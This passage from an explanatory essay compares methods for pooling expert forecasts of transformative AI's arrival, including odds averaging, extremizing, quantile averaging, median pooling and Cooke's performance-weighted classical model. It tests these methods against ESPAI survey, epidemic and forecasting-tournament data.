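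These results support averaging odds more strongly for a typical Metaculus question than for arrival dates. Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance that something would happen, and averaging odds may have done better because it gives more influence to low probabilities, which corrects for that error. AI experts have recently made the opposite error, expecting slower progress than occurred. For dates before the group's median, averaging odds usually lowers the combined probability of arrival, which makes the forecast later still. In the two-expert example, the probability falls from 26% to 11%.

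The tests also did not include the most difficult inputs, probabilities below 1% or above 99%, although an arrival survey has many such answers. The Metaculus comparison used probabilities between 1% and 99%. When Satopää and his colleagues returned to the geopolitical tournaments in 2022, they changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%.

### Extremizing

The adjustment in the 2014 paper, called extremizing, raises the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1, which moves the probability further from 50%. In the example with two clues, both experts said 80%, or odds of 4. Setting *a* = 2 gives odds of 16 and a probability of 94%, which is correct.

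The extremized forecast is correct only because the experts found independent clues. If both had seen the same clue, the right answer would be 80%, and extremizing would make a calibrated forecast overconfident. If they shared some of their information, the best power to raise the odds to would be between those two cases, but it can't be calculated from the two 80% answers alone.

How the experts' information fits together can matter even more than that. Suppose a dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and the highest card wins. The first two players each look at their own card and give the third player a 50% chance of winning. Either would have said 0% if they held the king, so the third player must have it and is certain to win, yet any average of the two answers is 50%.

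If 1,000 survey respondents had completely independent evidence and all started from a 50% chance, the right power would be 1,000. That would turn any majority opinion into near-certainty, and nobody recommends it. AI researchers share most of what they know. They read many of the same papers, see the same benchmark results and have often heard one another's forecasts. Even their private impressions come from working with similar systems.

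Forecasters usually choose the power by looking at past questions. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, the best values in the 2014 data lay between 1.161 and 3.921. Powers in that range would lower the 11% from the early and late experts to between 8% and 0.02%. On the 847 Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 slightly improved the Brier score of the recency-weighted odds pool, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened its logarithmic score from 0.370 to 0.386. A power of 1.5 did better on recent questions.

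Those gains may not carry over to new questions, because some power chosen in hindsight will nearly always improve past forecasts. By Metaculus's own measure, its community was 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% underconfident afterwards, so a power fitted to the early questions would have been too high for the later ones. The analyst who ran the comparison tried choosing the power from the previous 100 questions and applying it to new ones. Over the last 200 or so questions, the results were almost the same as those of the median and the ordinary odds average.

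Extremizing an arrival forecast also requires choosing which probability to move it away from. The usual formula moves it away from 50%, but independent evidence should move it away from whatever the experts believed before they had that evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the arithmetic for two experts who start from the same prior and both reach 25% after finding independent evidence. The combined answer should be 10% if their prior was 50%, and 50% if their prior was 10%. For arrival within 5 years, the prior could easily have been low, and the usual formula would then move the forecast in the wrong direction.

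One of the methods in Satopää and his colleagues' 2022 paper needs the forecasters' common prior. The tournament had not routinely collected it, so they used 50%, which is a defensible default for a large set of varied questions. A single unprecedented event has no obvious default prior and no past cases for choosing the extremizing power, so analysts should not extremize arrival forecasts.

### Zeros and ones in the ESPAI data

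Adamczewski tried to average odds in the ESPAI data, but the method failed because, at nearly every date, many respondents' fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1. The geometric mean multiplies the odds together, and a probability of 0 has odds of 0, so a single 0 makes the pooled probability 0 no matter what everyone else said. A single 1 likewise makes it 1. If the data contain both, the geometric mean is undefined.

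Part of this is a software problem. Ordinary computer arithmetic can store a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ but rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ up to 1, so extremely high probabilities count as certainties while equally extreme low ones do not. Better code could fix this rounding, but not the answers of the many respondents who typed 0% or 100% themselves.

Analysts usually handle answers of 0% or 100% by capping them, for instance by replacing everything below 1% with 1% and everything above 99% with 99%. The combined forecast then depends heavily on the cap. Suppose the late expert had given arrival within 5 years a 0% chance instead of 1.4%, while the early expert still said 50%.

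| Lowest probability allowed | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 25% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

The linear pool of 50% and 0% is 25%, the same as the odds pool with a cap of 10%. Adamczewski also found in the real data that, for both HLMI and FAOL, the linear pool resembled the geometric mean of odds with answers capped at about 10% and 90%.

Adamczewski considers that cap extreme. ESPAI's fixed-probabilities questions ask about 10% and 90%, so it would be odd to treat those probabilities as too extreme to trust. This is a fair criticism of the linear pool, since an expert who says 1% after thinking hard deserves more influence than one who says 10% without much thought. But respondents who typed 0% in a hurry may not have meant it literally, and any cap below 10% requires the analyst to decide what they meant.

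Many of the extreme values came from the curve fitting, not from respondents. The gamma fit turned one person's 90% into 99.98%, which multiplied the odds by 777. If 15% of the curves overstated the odds by that factor at the same date, the pooled odds would be 2.7 times too high. That would turn a pooled forecast of 50% into 73%, while the average of the probabilities would hardly move. Averaging odds therefore requires fitting the individual curves much more carefully.

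The logarithmic pool has a similar problem with the possibility that transformative AI never arrives. If just one expert has a gamma curve, which leaves no probability for "never", the pooled probability of "never" is zero, even if every other expert put it at 20%.

Adamczewski settled on the median of the respondents' probabilities at each date, but had very low confidence that it was an improvement. The median works even when some respondents give probabilities of zero or one, and on the Metaculus questions its scores fell between those of the linear pool and the odds pool. For all six ESPAI milestones where Adamczewski plotted both, the median curve starts below the linear pool and later rises above it, so it is more confident. However, the median can hide a minority's views. For FAOL by 2040, a large majority gave very low probabilities and a smaller group gave high ones. The linear pool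 reflects the smaller group's forecasts, but the median would barely change if everyone in that group moved from 60% to 99%.

For a survey like ESPAI, the linear pool is the best choice for the main curve, with the median shown beside it so readers can see how much the result depends on the formula. A small panel could reasonably use a logarithmic pool of densities if its members had time to think about small probabilities and gave an explicit chance of "never".

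## Combining the experts' years instead of their probabilities

In every method in the previous section, the analyst picks a date and combines the experts' probabilities for it. The analyst can also pick a probability and combine the dates the experts give for it. On a chart of cumulative curves, this means averaging the curves horizontally instead of vertically.

Statisticians call this quantile averaging, or Vincent averaging, after S. B. Vincent, who proposed it in 1912 in a thesis on the whiskers of white rats. If *Q*ᵢ(*p*) is the number of years until expert *i*'s curve reaches probability *p*, the combined wait is

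*Q*(*p*) = *w*₁*Q*₁(*p*) + *w*₂*Q*₂(*p*) + …

The early and late experts from the previous section have medians of 5 and 45 years, which average to a combined median of 25 years. The analyst can instead average the logarithms of the waiting times and convert back, which gives the geometric mean of the two medians, √(5 × 45) = 15 years. Both experts' curves are log-normal with a spread of 1, and so are both combined curves.

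| | Early expert | Late expert | Linear pool | Average of log years | Average of years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance within 2 years | 18% | 0.1% | 9% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Chance within 5 years | 50% | 1.4% | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| Years to a 10% chance | 1.4 | 12.5 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Years to a 50% chance | 5 | 45 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| Years to a 90% chance | 18 | 162 | 105 | 54 | 90 |

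The choice of method matters most for the near future. The linear pool reaches a 10% chance of transformative AI in about two years, while averaging the experts' years puts that point almost seven years away.

Averaging years gives the late expert most of the influence, because nobody can name a date earlier than today. If the early expert became certain that transformative AI would arrive tomorrow, the combined median would fall only from 25 years to 22.5. If the late expert's median rose from 45 years to 450, the combined median would rise to 227.5. With an average of log years, a tenfold increase or decrease in either expert's median changes the combined median by the same factor.

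### When disagreement is mostly noise

The case for quantile averaging depends on why the experts disagree. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, explain that a linear pool treats the forecasts as alternative predictions, one of which is true, while a quantile average treats them as uncertain estimates of a single true distribution. Under the second assumption, the differences between experts are errors, which the analyst should cancel out rather than add to the forecast's spread.

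Suppose the right forecast is log-normal with a median of 15 years and a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, so its middle 80% runs from 4.2 to 54 years. Many forecasters get the spread right, but each misplaces the median at random, typically by a factor of about two (a standard deviation of 0.8 on the log scale). The middle 80% of their linear pool runs from 2.9 to 77 years, because pooling adds their errors to the uncertainty about AI. Averaging log years recovers the right forecast. Averaging plain years gives the right shape but a median of 21 years, since doubling a wait adds more years than halving it removes.

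Some of the disagreement in ESPAI must be noise of this sort, because the gap between the answers to its two question formats contains no information about AI.

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) showed that the two methods always give the same mean, but that the quantile average has a lower variance. In the two-expert example, both methods give a mean of 41 years, but the standard deviation is 77 years for the linear pool and 54 for the quantile average. A sharper curve is an improvement if the linear pool is underconfident, as it is when the experts are calibrated. The quantile average can also do better when the pool is already overconfident. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the quantile average's shape, which has more probability on either side of the centre and less in the tails. Lichtendahl and colleagues tested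 the methods on forecasts of GDP growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and the results favoured averaging quantiles.

*Quantile Aggregation of Density Forecasts* (Busetti, 2017) also compared the methods, using mathematical analysis and simulations, and found that quantile averaging did better than both the linear and the logarithmic pool when the individual forecasts had large biases. This makes sense if some forecasters are much too early and others much too late, because their errors partly cancel. No method of averaging can cancel an error that most of the experts share, such as the recent tendency to expect slower progress than occurred.

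Quantile averaging also preserves a shape that the forecasts share. If every expert's forecast is a bell curve, the combined forecast is a bell curve too, and its mean and standard deviation are the averages of the experts' means and standard deviations. A linear pool of the same forecasts can have several humps. In *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021) regard preserving the shape as an advantage only if the shape is right. If the experts or the analyst chose bell curves for convenience, there is no reason to preserve them. Fakoor and colleagues likewise consider sharpness desirable only if it doesn't come at the expense of calibration.

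### Cooke's objection

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who has spent decades testing expert forecasts, thinks quantile averaging produces overconfident forecasts. In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (2022), he shows that the spread of the combined forecast doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are. Suppose one expert's 80% range is 2028 to 2032 and another's is 2068 to 2072. The quantile average has an 80% range of 2048 to 2052, as narrow as if they had agreed. It puts nearly all its probability on years that both experts consider almost impossible. If their forecasts are bell curves, the linear pool, which averages their probabilities, has an 80% range of about 2029 to 2071.

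Cooke traces the narrowness to the densities. At each probability level, the density of an equally weighted quantile average is the harmonic mean of the experts' densities at their own dates for that level:

1/*f*(*Q*(*p*)) = ½ [1/*f*₁(*Q*₁(*p*)) + 1/*f*₂(*Q*₂(*p*))]

A harmonic mean stays close to the smallest number. The harmonic mean of 0.01 and 0.99 is about 0.02, while their ordinary average is 0.5. So the combined density is low wherever any expert's density is low, which leaves little probability in the tails.

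The best evidence for the objection is a set of 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions from their own fields, along with the questions the studies were meant to answer. The researchers knew the true answers to the seed questions, so Cooke could test whether those answers fell within the combined forecasts' ranges as often as they should. At the usual 5% significance level, the quantile average failed this test in 28 studies and the equally weighted linear pool failed in 2. At the much stricter 0.1% level, the quantile average failed in 15 and the linear pool in 1.

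Quantile averaging beat the linear pool in about a third of the studies on Cooke's combined score, which multiplies a forecast's score for accuracy by a score for how informative, or concentrated, it is. The two methods' mean scores were almost equal, at 0.14 and 0.15. But quantile averaging did very badly in the studies where it failed, and a geometric mean reflects such failures much more strongly. *Progress with Out of Sample Validation* (Cooke and Colson, 2015) reported that, in an earlier set of 33 studies, the quantile average's geometric mean score was only 9% of the linear pool's.

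About three-quarters of the 530 experts would have failed the 5% test individually, so it isn't surprising that the wider linear pool did better. The result might have been different with well-calibrated experts. People forecasting AI's arrival are probably closer to Cooke's experts, since they are answering an unfamiliar question about an unprecedented event.

Combining dates can also make the central estimate worse. In Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), the median of the equally weighted linear pool had prediction errors 29% smaller than the equally weighted average of the experts' medians. When the researchers instead weighted experts by their accuracy on seed questions, the pool's median had errors 58% smaller than that same baseline, while the average of the experts' medians had errors 43% smaller.

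### Why averages of years fail on AI surveys

AI surveys have a more basic problem with averages of years, because a few respondents name dates thousands of years away. These are the answers of the roughly 875 people in ESPAI's 2023 round who gave dates for HLMI, in years from the survey:

| Chance of HLMI | Median answer | Mean answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5 | 41 |
| 50% | 20 | 1,310 |
| 90% | 50 | 457,000 |

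Quantile averaging would give the mean answers. It would put the 50% date in the year 3333, although half of these people gave 2043 or earlier. For FAOL, the mean answer for a 50% chance is 784,000 years and the median is 70.

The answers that ESPAI's analysts coded as 100 million years explain the mean for a 90% chance, but not the mean of 1,310 years for a 50% chance, because just one such answer among 875 would have raised that mean above 114,000 years. The 875 answers for a 50% chance add up to about 1.15 million years, and a single person who wrote "1,000,000" could account for most of that total, so excluding everyone who wrote "never" would not fix the problem.

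Averages of expert estimates can be unstable in other fields too. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) found that experts' percentage errors on questions with known answers are very fat-tailed, so an average can remain erratic even with many experts.

Averaging the logarithms of the years limits the influence of very distant dates. Changing one of 875 answers from 20 years to a million would raise the resulting geometric mean by only about 1%. But a single answer of zero years would make the combined wait zero, just as a single probability of zero makes the geometric mean of the odds zero. Adamczewski ran into numerical and conceptual problems of this kind and could combine years in the ESPAI data only by taking the median.

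Averaging years can fail when an expert thinks transformative AI may never arrive, and taking logarithms doesn't fix this. If she gives it a 30% chance of ever arriving, she can't name a year by which she thinks arrival is 40% likely. The analyst has to treat that year as infinitely far away, which makes the average infinite too. The combined curve therefore never rises above 30%, whatever the other experts believe.

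Suppose nine experts put the chance of "never" at 5% and a tenth expert puts it at 70%. The linear pool gives "never" 11.5%. Quantile averaging gives it 70%, because its combined chance of "never" always equals the highest chance any expert gives.

The usual fix is to average the experts' probabilities that transformative AI will arrive, and separately average the dates they give assuming it does. Answers to LEAP's AGI question suit this method, and because the dates must fall before 2100, no expert can give one late enough to distort the average.

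The repair still gives too much influence to experts who doubt that AGI will arrive. Suppose one expert gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving before 2100, with a conditional median of 2040, and another gives it a 10% chance, with a conditional median of 2090. Averaging their dates gives a conditional median of 2065. But if the analyst trusts both experts equally, the first contributes 90% of the total probability of arrival. A linear pool of the experts' overall curves accounts for this automatically.

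### The median across experts

The analyst can avoid most of these problems by taking the median across experts instead of the mean. The median gives the same curve whether she applies it to their probabilities for each date or to their dates for each probability, which is why Adamczewski chose it for his reanalysis.

The proof is short when the number of experts is odd. Let there be 2*k* − 1 experts, so the median is both the *k*-th smallest value and the *k*-th largest. Let *t* be any date and *p* any probability above zero.

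1. An expert's date for *p* is no later than *t* exactly when her probability of arrival by *t* is at least *p*. In symbols, *Q*ᵢ(*p*) ≤ *t* exactly when *F*ᵢ(*t*) ≥ *p*. This follows from the definition of a quantile as the first date at which the curve reaches *p*.
2. The median of the experts' dates is no later than *t* exactly when at least *k* experts have *Q*ᵢ(*p*) ≤ *t*.
3. By step 1, those are the same *k* or more experts who have *F*ᵢ(*t*) ≥ *p*.
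4. At least *k* experts have *F*ᵢ(*t*) ≥ *p* exactly when the median of their probabilities is at least *p*.

So the median date for *p* is no later than *t* if and only if the median probability by *t* is at least *p*. This holds for every *t* and *p*, so the two procedures give the same curve.

The proof also covers experts whose probability never reaches *p*, because the analyst can treat their dates as infinite and rank them last. In the panel of ten above, the median chance of "never" is 5%, and the one sceptic has no effect on it.

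With an even number of experts, the median is normally the average of the two middle values, so combining the experts' years can give a different result from combining their probabilities. For two experts, the median is the mean. The median of the early and late experts' dates is therefore 25 years, while the median of their probabilities reaches 50% after 15 years. In a survey with hundreds of respondents, the two middle answers are usually so close that the difference hardly matters.

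ESPAI's median curve starts below the linear pool and ends above it because the responses are skewed. At early dates, a minority of high probabilities raises the mean but not the median, and the reverse happens at late dates. Adamczewski finds that by 2500, most respondents' curves show FAOL as nearly certain, but enough respondents remain doubtful to keep the mean well below the median.

The median curve is also more concentrated. For HLMI and FAOL combined, it rises from a 20% chance to 80% in 55 years. The linear pool takes 79 years for HLMI alone (2031 to 2110) and almost 800 for FAOL alone (2051 to 2843).

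Part of this concentration is artificial, because the median ignores how far the other answers are from the middle one. The median can also be unstable when opinion splits into two camps, as it does for FAOL in 2080 and 2100. If 51% of respondents answer near 0% and 49% answer near 100%, the median is near 0%. If a few people switched sides, the median would move to nearly 100%, while the linear pool would stay near 50%.

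The median of the experts' medians is easy to confuse with the median of the pooled curve. The median of the medians is the middle one of the experts' 50% dates, which is also where the median curve reaches 50%. The median of the pooled curve is the date at which the average of the experts' probabilities reaches 50%. For the ESPAI respondents who gave dates for HLMI, the median of their medians was 20 years, but the linear pool of their fitted curves reached 50% after 17 years. The average of their medians was 1,310 years. A headline that "experts expect a 50% chance" by some year could refer to any of these.

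An outlier can shift the average of the experts' medians far more than the linear pool's median, and leave the median of their medians unchanged. Suppose a third expert, with a median of 10 years and the same spread, joins the early and late experts, whose medians are 5 and 45 years. The median of the three medians is then 10 years, the linear pool's median is 12.4 and the average of the medians is 20. If the late expert's median moves from 45 years to 450, the median of medians stays at 10, the linear pool's median rises to 14.5 and the average rises to 155.

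### Tests on epidemic forecasts

Epidemiologists have compared these methods on forecasts whose outcomes they could soon check. Between February 2021 and November 2022, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub collected projections of weekly cases, hospitalisations and deaths, most of them for several months ahead. Between four and nine teams took part in each round, and each submitted 23 quantiles for every quantity. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, scored three combinations:

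- the linear pool of all the models
- a trimmed linear pool, which drops the highest and lowest cumulative probability at each value and averages the rest
- the median of the models' quantiles

The trimmed pool did best on a score that penalises both wide ranges and misses. It also ranked in the top three against the individual models for 39 of the 42 combinations of round and quantity. Its 95% ranges contained the true value 79% of the time for cases, 80% for hospitalisations and 78% for deaths. The typical individual model's ranges did so only 40% to 42% of the time, so pooling corrected much but not all of the models' overconfidence.

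The Hub had made the trimmed pool its main method in the fourth round because its organisers thought the models represented different hypotheses about the epidemic rather than noisy copies of one forecast.

Shandross and colleagues compared pooling probabilities with combining quantiles more directly. They used forecasts of weekly flu hospitalisations in the United States that 42 models made one to four weeks ahead over two seasons. The last column shows how much each method improved on a simple baseline, measured with the same kind of score.

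| Method | True value inside 50% range | True value inside 95% range | Improvement over baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool | 57% | 96% | 27% |
| Median of quantiles | 48% | 81% | 20% |
| Mean of quantiles | 46% | 78% | 16% |

The linear pool's advantage came largely from the second season, when many models missed an unusually early and large peak. In calmer periods, combining quantiles worked better because the linear pool's ranges were too wide. Short-range COVID-19 forecasters have accordingly preferred the median of quantiles, while the Scenario Modeling Hub, which looked months ahead, preferred a pool of probabilities.

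Forecasts of transformative AI are more like the Hub's projections than like forecasts for a calm flu season. They look far ahead, the forecasters are probably overconfident, and many of the disagreements are about how AI progress works. This supports pooling probabilities, but only moderately. The Hub's researchers scored only the 31% of scenario-weeks in which the assumptions stayed closest to reality, and left out the weeks after an unexpected variant took over. An arrival forecast can't exclude surprises. Hospitalisations also have a true value every week, so these tests have no equivalent of transformative AI never arriving.

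The success of trimming is even harder to transfer. Dropping two models from a panel of four to nine removes 22% to 50% of it, but dropping two of ESPAI's 1,700 respondents would change almost nothing. An analyst would have to choose a percentage to trim, and the COVID-19 results give little guidance on what it should be for a survey that large.

The flu results suggest a way to use both curves. The linear pool's 95% ranges were about right and its 50% ranges were too wide, while the median of quantiles had the opposite pattern. If arrival forecasts behave similarly, the linear pool is the better guide to the chance of very early or very late arrival, and the median of quantiles may be the better guide to the middle of the distribution.

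## Weighting experts by how well they have been tested

The examples so far gave every expert the same weight. An analyst might prefer to give more weight to the experts who forecast best, but reputation doesn't help much in identifying them. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, reanalysed forecasts that 58 experts had made about the Great Barrier Reef. Some individuals had beaten their group's combined forecast, but their years of experience, peers' recommendations and self-ratings would not have identified them. ESPAI chooses its experts by where they publish and LEAP largely by citations and position, so neither selection method shows in advance which experts forecast well.

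The alternative is to test the experts on questions with known answers. The most thoroughly studied method is Cooke's classical model, which dates from the late 1980s. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the volcanic eruption on Montserrat, among many other subjects.

### The classical model

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the procedure in detail. In outline, it has six steps:

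1. The analyst writes about ten seed questions from the experts' field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will.
2. Each expert gives a 5%, 50% and 95% quantile for every seed question, and for the questions the study is really about.
3. The analyst counts how many true answers fell into each of the four intervals that an expert's quantiles mark out. Over many questions, a calibrated expert would have 5% of the answers below the 5% quantile, 45% on each side of the median and 5% above the 95% quantile. The calibration score is a p-value: the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would end up at least this far from those shares.
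4. The analyst calculates an information score, which measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a flat one.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight, and the others get weights proportional to their products.
6. The analyst forms a linear pool with these weights, scores it on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and compares it with the equally weighted pool.

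Suppose there are *M* seed questions, and *s*₁ to *s*₄ are the shares of true answers in an expert's four intervals. The expected shares *p*₁ to *p*₄ are 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The distance between them is

*D* = 2*M* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)]

The calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds *D*. (This is an approximation, and a rough one with only ten questions.)

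For the information score, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, and adds 10% at each end. If *r*₁ to *r*₄ are the shares of that range that the expert's four intervals take up, the score for one question is

*I* = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*r*₁) + *p*₂ ln(*p*₂/*r*₂) + *p*₃ ln(*p*₃/*r*₃) + *p*₄ ln(*p*₄/*r*₄)

The expert's overall information score is the average over the seed questions.

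This example uses two invented experts who answered ten questions about percentages. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert's ranges are the same width on every question, and the full range is 0 to 100.

| | Overconfident expert | Careful expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical quantiles (5%, 50%, 95%) | 40, 50, 60 | 30, 50, 70 |
| True answers in the four intervals | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 4, 1 |
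| Calibration score | 0.0018 | 0.83 |
| Information score | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Product | 0.002 | 0.46 |
| Weight without a cutoff | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Weight with a cutoff of 0.05 | 0% | 100% |

The overconfident expert's ranges are half as wide, which doubles the information score. But six of the ten answers fell outside those ranges, when a calibrated expert would expect only one to, so the calibration score is more than 400 times lower. Cooke designed the scores so that experts can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

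Weights this unequal can determine an arrival forecast. The early and late experts from the previous two sections give transformative AI a 50% and a 1.4% chance of arriving within 5 years, and pooling them with equal weights gives 26%. The pool without a cutoff gives 1.6% if the early expert turns out to be the overconfident one, and 50% if the late expert does.

The scores are also sensitive to luck. If one more answer had fallen below the careful expert's 5% quantile instead of just above it, that expert's calibration score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, says that ten questions are enough to identify only large differences between experts, which he considers acceptable because the differences within a panel are usually large.

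The cutoff is meant to keep experts honest, because with it they get the best expected score in the long run only by stating what they believe. Analysts usually choose the cutoff that gives the pool its highest score on the seed questions, and Cooke notes that this typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. He thinks the remaining experts' answers already reflect what the others know. That is easier to accept for a question about ice sheets than for the arrival of transformative AI, on which experts disagree by decades.

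The model also assumes that every answer is a continuous quantity with a 95% quantile, but an expert who gives a 20% chance of non-arrival has no 95% date. The analyst can still take the weights from the seed questions and apply them to the experts' full curves. A popular variant of the model won't work, because it recalculates the information score for each question to give experts less influence where they feel less sure. Even if every expert could name a 95% date, this variant would favour those with the narrowest arrival forecasts.

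### Tests of performance weights

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, collected 33 studies that analysts had carried out for clients between 2006 and March 2015. Each study had a panel of 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 seed questions. In all but one study, weighting experts by performance gave their pooled judgment a higher combined score (calibration times information) than weighting them equally.

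That comparison favors performance weights because it uses the same answers to choose the weights and to judge them. Colson and Cooke therefore calculated the weights from 80% of each study's seed questions and scored both pools on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. The performance-weighted pool scored better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of it doing so in at least 26 studies would be about 0.001.

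Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, repeated the cross-validation on 49 studies, and performance weights did better than equal weights in 42. The gain came from sharper forecasts, though calibration was slightly worse. On questions left out of the weighting, the average calibration score was 0.43 for the performance-weighted pools and 0.54 for the equally weighted pools. Both are good, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. In the earlier 33 studies, the performance-weighted pools were about twice as informative, which is roughly equivalent to halving the width of a 90% range. This is useful because linear pools tend to be too wide.

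The improvement depends on having at least one very good expert. In the 49 studies, when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, the combined score of the performance-weighted pool was typically 2.1 times that of the equally weighted pool. When no expert scored above 0.5, it was typically only 1.2 times as high.

For central estimates, most of the benefit comes from pooling whole distributions, whatever the weights. In the published figures, which update the 2019 figures in the previous section, the pooled median's typical error was only about 12% smaller with performance weights than with equal weights.

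Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. For each of 49 studies, they shuffled the answers to every seed question among the panel's members 1,000 times, which created imaginary experts with no lasting skill. If the real differences were luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have been above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in two or three studies, but it was in 20. They estimate that luck could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

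### What the critics found

In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen was the first to test the weights on questions that had not been used to set them. As Colson and Cooke recount, Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage when they extended the test to 28 studies, but not when they extended it to 40.

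Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and gives an example with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80%, and another puts it at 20%. After five heads and five tails, they have done equally well and get equal weights, so the pooled chance of heads is 50%, which is correct. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert appears to have done better and gets four times the weight, so the pool gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Likewise, if the analyst removes a head, the pool gives that head only a 32% chance. Over all ten tosses, the probability the pool gives to the actual results is 99% lower than it would be with equal weights.

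The bias is real because removing an answer always favours the expert whom that answer counts against. On ten new tosses with five heads and five tails, the same lopsided weights would help as often as they hurt, and the likelihood would fall by only half. It would still fall because weights estimated from a few questions add noise when the experts are equally good. Leaving out 20% of the questions should produce a milder version of the same bias, so the 42 wins out of 49 may understate the advantage.

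A more lasting concern is that the combined score is the classical model's own yardstick, and Cooke has co-written most of the large validation studies. Someone who cared only about calibration would have preferred equal weights out of sample. There is some support from a different measure, though. In a test by Eggstaff and colleagues on older studies, which Colson and Cooke describe, the performance-weighted pool's median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted pool's in 74% of 75 million predictions. (Those predictions come from many overlapping splits of 62 studies, so the number of independent tests is far smaller.)

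Hemming and colleagues tried the model on the Great Barrier Reef forecasts, in which eight groups had answered 13 questions. The median group's combined score was 0.41 with equal weights and 0.50 or 0.60 with optimised performance weights, depending on the variant. As in Cooke's data, the gain came from narrower ranges, not better calibration. Hemming and colleagues call the improvement modest and stress that it is not guaranteed. In some groups, the optimised pool's best estimate was worse than the median individual's. They also tested the weights only on the questions they had used to set them, so the gain may be overstated.

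Their practical complaint is just as relevant to AI. Although the Great Barrier Reef is closely monitored, they struggled to write questions about it whose answers would be known within three to six months. They also point out that nobody knows how distantly related a seed question can be to the real question and still be a useful test.

### Whether seed questions exist for AI arrival

Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by how close they are to the question of interest. The best are predictions in the same domain, and the last resort is questions about the past in a neighbouring domain. For a study of *Salmonella* in one country's provinces, an analyst can base seed questions on earlier outbreaks there. But transformative AI has never arrived, so no seed question can test experts on earlier arrivals.

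An analyst can test forecasters on nearer-term questions about AI, such as benchmark scores, the length of task a system can complete, company revenue and the share of work that involves AI. Enough of these questions now have known answers to see how forecasters have done.

The oldest large set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters made forecasts in 2022 and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 questions, out of 172, that have resolved. These are the probabilities that the two groups gave to what actually happened in AI:

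| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters' forecast of this event has a Brier score of 0.95, and the experts' forecast has a score of 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

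The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. So these forecasters were not sceptical about new technology in general. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

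A later survey had better results. At the turn of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, began asking its readers for forecasts for the end of that year, and 421 people answered. Most who had worked on AI had five years of experience or less, and half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes:

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
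| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

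Some respondents also gave 80% ranges. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the outcome, which is close to good calibration, but for revenue only 58% did. These forecasters underestimated AI revenue by nearly half, even though they were more bullish on AI than almost anybody.

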